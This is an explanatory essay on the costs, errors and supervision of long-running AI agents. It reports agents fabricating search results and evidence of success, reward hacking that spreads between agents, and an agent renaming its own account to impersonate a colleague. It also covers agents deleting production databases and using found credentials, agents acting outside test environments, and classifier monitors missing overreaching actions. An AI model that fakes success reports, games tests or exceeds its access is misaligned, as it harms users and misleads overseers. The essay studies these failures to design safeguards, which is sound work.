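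The agent made a bad estimate and repeated an action that wasn't idempotent. If reapplying the template had left the existing servers unchanged, the operator would have paid for one oversized set instead of several.

A run like this can also harm people who never agreed to it. Most DN42 members run small rented servers. A 20-gigabit-per-second scan sends 200 times as much data as a 100-megabit connection can carry, so even a small part of it aimed at a server with that connection would crowd out all other traffic. The members also spent hours dealing with the agent, and afterwards they banned it and made a rule that only real people could take part. Limiting requests per second to each outside service would address this harm directly, while a cap on the operator's spending would have reduced it only by accident.

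Token counts also exclude the cost of staff time. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* reports an estimate that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of a customer-service task at a bank, and tokens 20% to 25%. At those proportions, an agent that used half as many tokens but needed twice as much oversight would make the task considerably more expensive.

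### Alerts, budgets and caps

| Remedy | What it stops | How late it acts | Damage from an abrupt stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Nothing until someone responds | Minutes after an event, or up to a day after the spending | None from the alert itself |
| Soft budget | New work, if the model complies | After the limit, by one expensive step plus the summary | Little, because the agent finishes its edit |
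| Hard cap outside the model | All further spending that passes through it | Before the next call, if the harness reserves the cost first | Half-finished changes, lost work, rented machines left running |
| Shared budget for parent and children | Copies of the limit adding up | Depends on whether it is soft or hard | Every agent may stop at once |
| Event-driven waking | Repeated checking | Immediately, because the checks never happen | None, but the agent sleeps on if the event gets lost |

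An alert's usefulness depends on what triggers it. According to InfoQ, AWS billing data can be up to 24 hours old. AWS budgets use the same data, so they can act only after the money has been spent. The log of actions in an AWS account records a new server within minutes. An alert on that log could have reached the DN42 operator on the first day, though it would not have helped an operator who was asleep. Account rules that forbid large servers work better because AWS refuses the request even if nobody is awake.

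A soft budget, like the one in goal mode, triggers a prompt for the model to wrap up. *Codex CLI /goal*, a guide from May 2026, recommends 100,000 to 500,000 tokens for a small fix and 2 to 10 million for a large migration. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the budget counts every token the model reads, including earlier turns it rereads, 10 million tokens would last only 99 turns. The budget lasts far longer if cached tokens don't count, so the user needs to know which tokens the harness counts.

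A hard cap doesn't depend on what the model does. Churchill recommends checking it before each paid action, which would have stopped the accounting agent at whatever limit the company had set. The check has to account for actions in progress. Otherwise, if 100 agents check the budget when $1 remains and each starts a 50-cent call, they spend $50. The harness can prevent this by reserving a call's maximum cost before making it and releasing whatever the call doesn't use.

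Providers don't always enforce their caps this strictly. Morales reports for Tom's Hardware that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap received an $18,000 bill. An attacker had found an old key and sent 60,000 requests, but a runaway agent could also reach such a cap. Codex's usage limit is deliberately less strict, blocking new turns but generally letting the current one finish, according to a guide by Inventive HQ. This protects half-finished work, but an agent on an eight-hour turn could run for several hours past the limit.

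An abrupt stop can waste money as well as leave actions half finished. A user in the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* complains that when a limit stops a task before it finishes, the allowance used on it is lost. A cap on tokens can also increase other spending, because the agent is no longer running to shut down rented servers. Giving each server an expiry time when the agent creates it avoids this.

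It usually makes sense to combine the two kinds of budget, with the soft limit far enough below the hard one for the agent to finish. With a 300,000-token context, ten calls to save files and write a summary read 3 million tokens in total, so a gap of 500,000 would cut the agent off after the first call.

One looping child agent can use up a shared budget and stop the others, so it helps to limit each child's spending as well. If ten children share $50 and none may spend more than $8, a difficult task can still get more than its equal share of $5, while a runaway uses at most 16% of the money. Products that share an allowance have the same problem. *The Shared Agentic Credit Pool* (2026) describes how one OpenAI allowance covers ChatGPT, Codex and ChatGPT for Excel, among others, so a coding agent that loops overnight can leave its user unable to use ChatGPT for Excel in the morning.

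Event-driven waking is the only one of these remedies that removes wasted spending without interrupting useful work. It doesn't stop retry loops, and it can increase spending on messages between agents if every message counts as an event. It also needs a fallback alarm in case a notification is lost. Relux Works recommends switching on the sleep tool for all models, waiting for all child processes with a single call, and setting a budget for every goal, but it had not yet tested this at scale.

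Caps are difficult to set because a low one interrupts expensive work that somebody wants. Past runs give a starting point. A cap at ten times rulestack's median would have stopped the 23-hour turn after about 800 million tokens, less than a quarter of what it eventually used. If the work was worth continuing, the team could have raised the cap and resumed from a checkpoint.

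## Unattended errors: how mistakes enter, last and spread

A spending cap doesn't stop an agent that makes a mistake while staying under budget. For example, the renewal agent misreads a $400 price ceiling as $500 and saves the wrong figure in its notes. The manager's email with the right figure is still in the inbox, but the agent doesn't reread it and the manager doesn't read the notes. This is an unattended error, one that persists because no person, agent or checking program able to correct it is looking at it. The error would still be unattended if the manager watched the agent's outgoing emails but they didn't mention the ceiling.

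### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) define these terms for agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the run's state, and a failure is a violation of what the run was supposed to deliver. If an agent misreads a $400 price ceiling as $500, the misreading is the fault, the saved $500 is the error, and a contract signed at $460 is the failure. If every supplier quotes less than $400, the error never becomes a failure.

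Their main example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns (single actions) reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes.

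The fault was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. It led to two errors. The agent falsely believed it had asked Alex, and the company's records contained a false name. The failure was that the agent copied no code and started no server. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, had external effects. Restoring a checkpoint would have removed the false belief but left the account with the wrong name.

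### Do small error rates compound?

People often argue that long runs are bound to fail because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the chance that it gets *N* steps right in a row is *p*^*N*. For an agent that is right 99.9% of the time, over 2,000 steps, that is

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

At 99% per step, the chance falls below one half after only 69 steps.

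The arithmetic correctly gives the chance of a run with no errors. This equals the chance of success only if the steps are independent, the agent never recovers from an error, and every error makes the task fail.

The evidence is clearest against the second assumption, that agents never recover from errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of successful runs by coding agents had recovered from at least one error. Even partial recovery changes the result a lot. An agent that makes an error in one step in a thousand but fixes nine out of ten errors has an 82% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of finishing 2,000 steps with no unfixed errors.

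Many errors do no harm even if nobody fixes them. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent requests to software services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did them one at a time. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which looks mainly at the end of the chain and skips some intermediate checks. This inflates the agents' scores, though many real jobs are also judged mainly by the end result.

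Agents sometimes do worse on long tasks than they would if their errors were independent. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where independent errors would imply 33%. This may be because an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to stick to it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. Accuracy could also have fallen because the last steps of a task are harder.

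Plotting success against task length can't show whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a run. Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results fit a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, and concluded in 2026 that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can't support the later conclusion. Suppose half of all jobs carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. By step 50, nearly all the surviving runs are on jobs with the 1% risk, so the average is about 1.1%, even though the risk for each job hasn't changed.

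To get around this, the same paper gave two models a short and a long version of each problem. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for a long one.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model (a baseline for comparison) but not a confirmed law. Wang and colleagues give a slightly richer model with invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, while a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good and some chance of recovering. With no chance of recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance per step, about 60% do. Halving the rate of new errors without any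 recovery would raise survival only to about 31%, so in this model repairing errors quickly helps more than making half as many.

### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs to find where faults begin and what could have caught them. In these runs, teams of agents answered research questions or wrote programs. The runs came from two public collections, with 88 from one called Who&When.

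Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields, such as where the fault began and whether anything contradicted it. It had to tie each event to a specific step so that readers could check it. The researchers report no comparison with people doing the same annotation, but for the 88 Who&When runs they had human labels marking the step that decided the failure. Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. Across all 88, its starting point was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11, and the researchers checked those 11 by hand. Some difference is reasonable, because a fault can begin well before the step that decides the outcome.

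In the Who&When runs, the median fault came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two thirds of the run's length. Across all 95 runs, 42% of faults were wrong decisions by agents that had the information they needed. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input and didn't act on it. The agent never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. One checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

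An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34, usually with a new plan or another try. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent returned to the same loop.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already spread to state shared by several agents.

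The researchers found one problem by searching the text of all 184 runs in Who&When, without relying on Claude's judgement. In 26 of the 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the main agent crashed. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers blamed one of the other agents for 21 of those 25 failures, so a developer who trusted their labels would have tried to fix an agent that hadn't caused the final answer.

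### What a sample of failures leaves out

The sample contains only failures, which makes some of these numbers look worse than they are. If an agent notices an error and removes it, the run will probably succeed and never enter the sample. Suppose 1,000 runs contain one error each, agents fix 900 of the errors, and the other 100 runs fail. A study of those failures would find no successful repairs. The sample also can't show how often agents fail, or whether agents in successful runs make better use of the evidence they get. It contains no cases of damage to outside systems, since almost all the agents worked in isolated test environments.

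Zhao and colleagues' study partly fills this gap because 610 of its 1,794 runs succeeded. The runs come from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, but people made the final decision on each one. Two people independently annotated every failed run.

Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, were beyond recovery by about step 12 and had shown the first visible sign of trouble by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Visible signs of error were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. This supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that agents often fail even when they can see evidence of the error. It doesn't prove that responding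 caused the success, since signs may be harder to interpret on harder tasks.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message. The agent proceeded as if the command had worked and built the entire site in the wrong place. No error message appeared until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project.

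Agents seem to depend heavily on such messages. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but did badly when nothing prompted them. In a test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents noticed 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible, as the $500 ceiling does.

Agents' reports also become less reliable after a run goes wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 26% of failed runs included fabricated evidence of success, and most of the fabrication began after the run was beyond recovery. A supervisor who reads only the final report may therefore see nothing unusual in the worst runs.

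"Beyond recovery" is a judgement made in hindsight and means only that nobody saw the agent recover. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested recoverability more directly by restarting agents from saved points in 47 failed coding runs and seeing which restarts succeeded. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through a run. This is close to Zhao and colleagues' medians of step 7 and a run length of 27 steps, so the early onset of faults probably isn't an artefact of how people or models annotate runs.

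### How cheating spreads

An error can also outlast the agent that made it if other agents read its work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by having it return the wrong answer that the test required. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

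Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because acceptance acts as permission and because the record contains working code that passes the test. Rejection withdraws the permission but leaves the code in the record. Removing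 rejected cheats from the record might work better, but Vaid didn't test this.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment cheating rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw six honest teammates fail. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far a cheat spreads depends greatly on the task.

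Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed the cheat as accepted.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on new work, mainly within the same conversation. On a second problem in that conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

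Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so it would be risky to assume that one company's models are immune.

### Copied errors and shared ones

Forty subagents can make the same mistake because they copied it from each other, or because they all run the same model, which misreads the same clause in the same way every time. You can distinguish these causes by comparing how often the model makes the mistake alone with how often it does so after seeing another agent make it.

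Vaid's experiments contain both kinds. In the first round of one experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the shared record was empty, so they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The 33% therefore mostly reflects agents reacting to the same wording, while the jump to 94% is spread.

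Shared errors are a particular problem for voting, in which several agents do the same step and the majority answer wins. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But *LEAD* (2026) found that errors on one puzzle were concentrated on a few hard steps, where a model could be wrong more than half the time. If each agent is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, and adding more copies makes this worse. The hard steps often differed between models, so adding a different model would help more than adding another copy.

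Separating the agents stops one from copying another's error, but it doesn't prevent errors that every copy of the model makes independently. A different model helps with those, but it could still copy a cheat from the record.

### A deleted database

Unattended errors do the most damage when they lead to an action that the user can't reverse. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (who blogs as alexeyondata), describes in detail one such case from 26 February 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS and, against the agent's advice, added the site to the set-up that ran an online course platform to save $5 to $10 a month. The platform held two and a half years of students' work.

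This set-up used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a state file. The file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began to create duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets.

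The agent unpacked those files and replaced its state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then wrote that it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that sounded logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the database, the servers and network around it, and the automatic backups.

The fault closest to the deletion was replacing the state file, though Fortune (2026) traces the root cause to the mistake in setting up the new laptop. The error was that the state file now listed the live platform, and the failure was the loss of that platform. Grigorev was at the computer the whole time and read the agent's announcement, but the error was unattended because nobody was looking at the state file.

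Grigorev could not restore the data himself. AWS found a copy that didn't appear in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Other users have been less lucky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents destroyed, overwrote or leaked files. The damage was at least partly permanent in 40% of the reports where the outcome was known.

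### Comparing four remedies

For each failed run, Wang and colleagues' annotator judged which controls could have detected the error and responded to it. The percentages in the table overlap because several controls could have done so in the same run. They are based on the annotator's judgement of recorded runs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

| Remedy | Failed runs within reach | What it catches best | What it misses |
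|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | 74% | Evidence that the agent ignored | Errors that the reviewer shares, and harm done before the review |
| Fixed task contract | 67% | Work outside the job, and garbled instructions | False beliefs about the world, and mistakes in the contract itself |
| Fresh check of the environment | 43% | Outdated or invented beliefs | Bad decisions based on correct facts |
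| Trial run before an irreversible action | Not assessed | An action aimed at the wrong target | Harm that the trial itself causes, and lists that nobody reads |

An independent reviewer avoids the bias of agents that grade their own work, but it also has to read what the agent didn't use and know what the task required. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and judge whether they were already beyond recovery. It caught 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when it had only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. When the reviewer raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time, but it almost never raised one while the agent could still recover. On this evidence, a reviewer is better at stopping bad work from being accepted than at rescuing the run.

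Reviewers also skip work. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review. In most of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. It makes sense to require reviewers to list the files they checked, so that a program can compare that list with the files they were assigned.

A task contract is a record, fixed at the start of a job, of the intended result, what the job excludes, what counts as evidence of completion and what the agent may change. In the Alex Turner case, the contract would have excluded changes to user accounts, and the harness could have blocked the renaming. A contract also helps when agents pass instructions along. In a fifth of the runs of the CaptainAgent system, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task. If every agent had received the user's original words,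 at least one might have noticed the discrepancy. But if the contract itself contains a mistake, such as the wrong price ceiling, the agents will be held to that mistake.

Fresh checks often take the least effort of the four controls. One command would have shown GPT-5 which folder it was in, and one look at the chat would have shown who had received the question for Alex. Knowing which beliefs to check is harder, because an agent that has made a false assumption has no particular reason to doubt it. Recording the source of every stored fact helps, since a fact without a source is an obvious one to check. In Wang and colleagues' study, this was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other control.

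A trial run shows what a command would do without doing it. A trial of the destroy command would have listed Grigorev's course database among the things to delete, but that would have helped only if somebody read the list. Grigorev now has the agent produce only a plan, then reads it and runs the commands personally. This is practical for a command run once a week, but not for one an agent runs every few minutes.

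The trial also has to be harmless. In July 2026, a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair a website's database on its own. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent ran a command that plans database changes. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database to work in, and the agent gave it the live one. According to Prisma, which makes the tool, the command wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The command emptied all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the data. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a new version of the tool that has no shadow database. This is a better fix than a warning because the agent can no longer make that mistake.

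Services can also delay an irreversible action. In another case, an agent found an access token on a user's computer and used it to delete a database hosted by Railway. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions on Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both. The delay inconveniences few people, since most don't need their data to disappear at once, but it helps only if somebody notices the deletion within two days. Delays are much less suitable for payments and urgent emails, where waiting can do harm.

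## Supervising work that outlasts anyone's attention

Noticing a problem in time is usually the job of the run's supervisor, the person answerable for the run and entitled to change or stop it. The job gets harder as runs grow, for reasons that form an argument:

1. A supervisor controls a run only if they can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm happens.
2. Long runs lengthen the time between looks.
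3. Fan-out raises the number of actions per look.
4. A stop undoes nothing and may not reach every part of the run.

So some limits have to hold when nobody is watching.

A rough calculation shows how much the time between looks matters. Suppose a supervisor checks a run every *T* minutes, a problem starts at a random moment, and the harm becomes permanent *h* minutes later. Deciding and stopping take *d* minutes, and a look reveals the problem with probability *q*. If *h* − *d* is shorter than *T*, the chance of preventing the harm is

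*q* × (*h* − *d*) / *T*

Suppose a problem causes permanent harm after an hour. A supervisor who checks every eight hours, never misses a problem and needs ten minutes to decide and stop it has about a 10% chance of stopping it in time. Deciding and stopping instantly would raise that chance only to 12.5%, but checking every hour, even with the ten-minute delay, would raise it to 83%. In the eight hours between checks, forty agents that each act every ten seconds take 115,200 actions.

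### Objections to the argument

A supervisor may not have to notice every problem, because the agent can ask for help, but it asks only about problems it suspects. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking is fairly safe, since the agent waits for the answer. But an agent that has saved the wrong price ceiling has no reason to ask, and agents in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined often overlooked evidence against their errors.

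Long gaps between human checks matter less if another model checks the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, which here is a language model that allows or blocks actions, reviews shell commands, web requests and other potentially harmful actions before the harness carries them out. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might influence its decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. If the rate is 17% and misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five such actions in a run gets through is 61%.

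The classifier can also end a run that has done nothing wrong. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code hands over to a person or, if the run has no way to ask one, ends the process. At that rate, a harmless run would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions. Still, an automated reviewer is itself a limit that holds when nobody is watching, so anyone who relies on one has already accepted the argument's conclusion.

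As models improve, agents can take more actions between checks without making more mistakes. If agents take forty times as many actions but make errors a fortieth as often, the supervisor has the same number of errors to find. This may well happen in some kinds of work. But rare errors are also harder to find. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research showing that people who trust automation more are less likely to detect its failures. People also intervene less as agents get better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less was a sensible response to a better agent, but it left fewer chances to notice a rare mistake.

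Finally, a stop doesn't need to undo anything if the agent works in a reversible workspace, such as a separate copy of a program's files. The supervisor can discard the copy, including whatever the agent did after the stop command. This objection largely succeeds for work that can stay in a workspace until somebody reviews it, but it fails for jobs whose purpose is an external effect, such as renewing a contract. From a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, but at that rate about 920 of those 115,200 actions would be irreversible. The workspace also has to prevent the agent from acting outside it. Some laboratories' agents acted outside their test environments in 2026, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes one company's response.

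### How people supervise in practice

Most agent work is unattended only briefly. In Anthropic's February report, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. In the autumn, only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes. By early January that threshold had risen to 45 minutes, and it has fallen somewhat since. But Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three sets of changes ready in the morning.

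People supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

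That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user prevented a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already got enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. All of these were interactive sessions, where somebody is often nearby, whereas an agent running overnight probably gets no interruptions.

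Agents also seem to get less human supervision on harder tasks. When customers' agents made tool calls through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude estimated them and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people and found that the agent did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. The people best able to spot a mistake may therefore go the longest between checks.

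### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post on auto mode. This rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading the prompts, because approving 97% is about right if 97% of the commands are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do exercise judgement when they have a real decision to make.

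An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence of fatigue. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands instead of 89.0%. But these testers had also been clicking through routine prompts. A person who saw only the few doubtful commands would probably pay more attention.

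Anthropic sells auto mode, and the testers had less at stake than engineers protecting their own database, so the gap may be much smaller in serious work. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The decline over a session is easier to believe, because people treat other warnings the same way. tianpan.co (2026) cites a 2013 study in which users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate.

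Without a model reviewer, agents' actions often went unchecked. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and nearly half of command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Since 14 August, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, so a model now handles routine approvals for many users.

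### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | Failure it meets | Failure it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions that expire | Access that outlasts its purpose | Harm before the expiry | Work stops if the job runs late |
| Limits on depth and spending, held outside the agent | Runaway growth | A cheap but harmful action | Interrupted work that somebody wants |
| A run that stops unless a person renews it | A run that everybody has forgotten | Harm between renewals | Hours lost overnight |
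| Approval before irreversible actions | Harm that a person would recognise | Actions that nobody marked as irreversible | Waiting and fatigue |
| Logs the agent can't alter | Missing or false records | Harm in progress | Storage, privacy and reading time |
| A register of live runs | Parts of a run that a stop would miss | Anything that never registered | Upkeep |
| Rehearsed stops | Stop controls that don't work | Problems that nobody notices | Interrupted work |

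An expiry date on an agent's access works only if the service enforces it. If the mail server rejects the agent's credential after 6 p.m. on Friday, a forgotten script that uses the same credential to send suppliers hourly reminders also fails, even if no stop command reached it. Short-lived permissions suit single steps better than whole runs. For example, the agent could get an hour's access to the payment system once the director has signed.

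*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, argues that conventional permission systems don't suit agents and proposes a model that learns how users decide and manages permissions for them. This could reduce permission prompts, but a prediction from past decisions can't show that the user still wants the job done. If the model also renewed expired permissions, they would in effect never expire.

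The limits on depth and spending are the hard budgets and task counts from earlier sections. An agent may ask for higher limits, but only the supervisor should be able to raise them.

Under a renewal rule, the harness pauses the run at the next safe boundary unless a person has confirmed it within a set period. The run therefore pauses even if the supervisor is ill or has left the company, whereas a stop command needs someone to send it. Choosing the period is the hard part. With four hours, the agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. would have paused at 2 a.m. with three hours of work left. Twelve hours would have let it finish, but would also let a faulty run continue all night.

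Renewals take attention too. Twenty runs with a four-hour period need 120 renewals a day, and people would soon approve those without reading them as well. Since users do reject plans, it would probably help to make a renewal look more like a plan, showing the original instruction, the external effects so far and the next steps on a single screen.

Approval is more practical when it covers only irreversible actions. At a rate of 0.8%, a run of 5,000 actions contains 40 irreversible ones. Forty prompts would still dull a person's attention, and the agent would have to wait at each one. For the supplier contracts, the agent could instead prepare one table with the price and length of every renewal. The director approves it row by row, and the harness then blocks any contract that differs from its row.

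The harness has to make that comparison because it is easy to read an approval too broadly. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the auto mode classifier identified the danger but mistook something in the session for consent. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (tidy a set of proposed code changes), and the agent overwrote the code's saved history. Delegation makes this worse, because a subagent receives its parent's instruction as if the user had written it. Auto mode therefore also checks each assignment before it reaches the subagent. A check like this might have caught some of the work in the run with 826 child tasks.

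Government security agencies also favour selective approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance for organisations that build or use agents. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, it recommends that humans oversee high-impact or irreversible actions, and that organisations start agents on low-risk tasks and give them more autonomy only as security controls mature.

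An agent can't alter a log if its credentials don't give it access. The harness writes the entries, or preferably the outside service does. Each entry can also contain a short fingerprint computed from the previous one, so that deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Somebody has to store the newest fingerprint elsewhere, or the last entries could be deleted unnoticed. With such a log, nobody would have to guess whether the agent in the 826-task run deleted its own records, but the log would not have prevented any of the tasks. A log kept by the harness also leaves out whatever bypasses the harness, like the paid requests missing from one user's Codex log. At five seconds per entry, a person needs about seven hours to read 5,000 actions, so a program has to pick out the ones worth reading.

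To stop a whole run, somebody has to know what belongs to it. A register lists every live run with its supervisor, child tasks, alarms, credentials and rented servers. People forget to fill it in, so it is better for the harness to create the entries and issue credentials only to registered runs. The model provider often can't keep the register for its customers. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one run.

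According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a provider's basic task under European law is to compile an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. That inventory covers what the agent can do and reach, but a supervisor who may have to stop it also needs to know what is running at that moment.

Only a test can show whether a stop reaches everything on the register. OpenAI's automatic stop, for example, failed in the September incident. A team can pause a practice run and count the emails, payments and new child tasks that still follow. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells stop controls, recommends a stop that people use in normal operation rather than one saved for emergencies. A team that pauses its agents through the emergency control every night tests it 30 times a month. Even so, a control that fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance of passing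 all 30 tests, and stopping agents on a quiet night is easier than stopping them in a real emergency.

### Who is answerable

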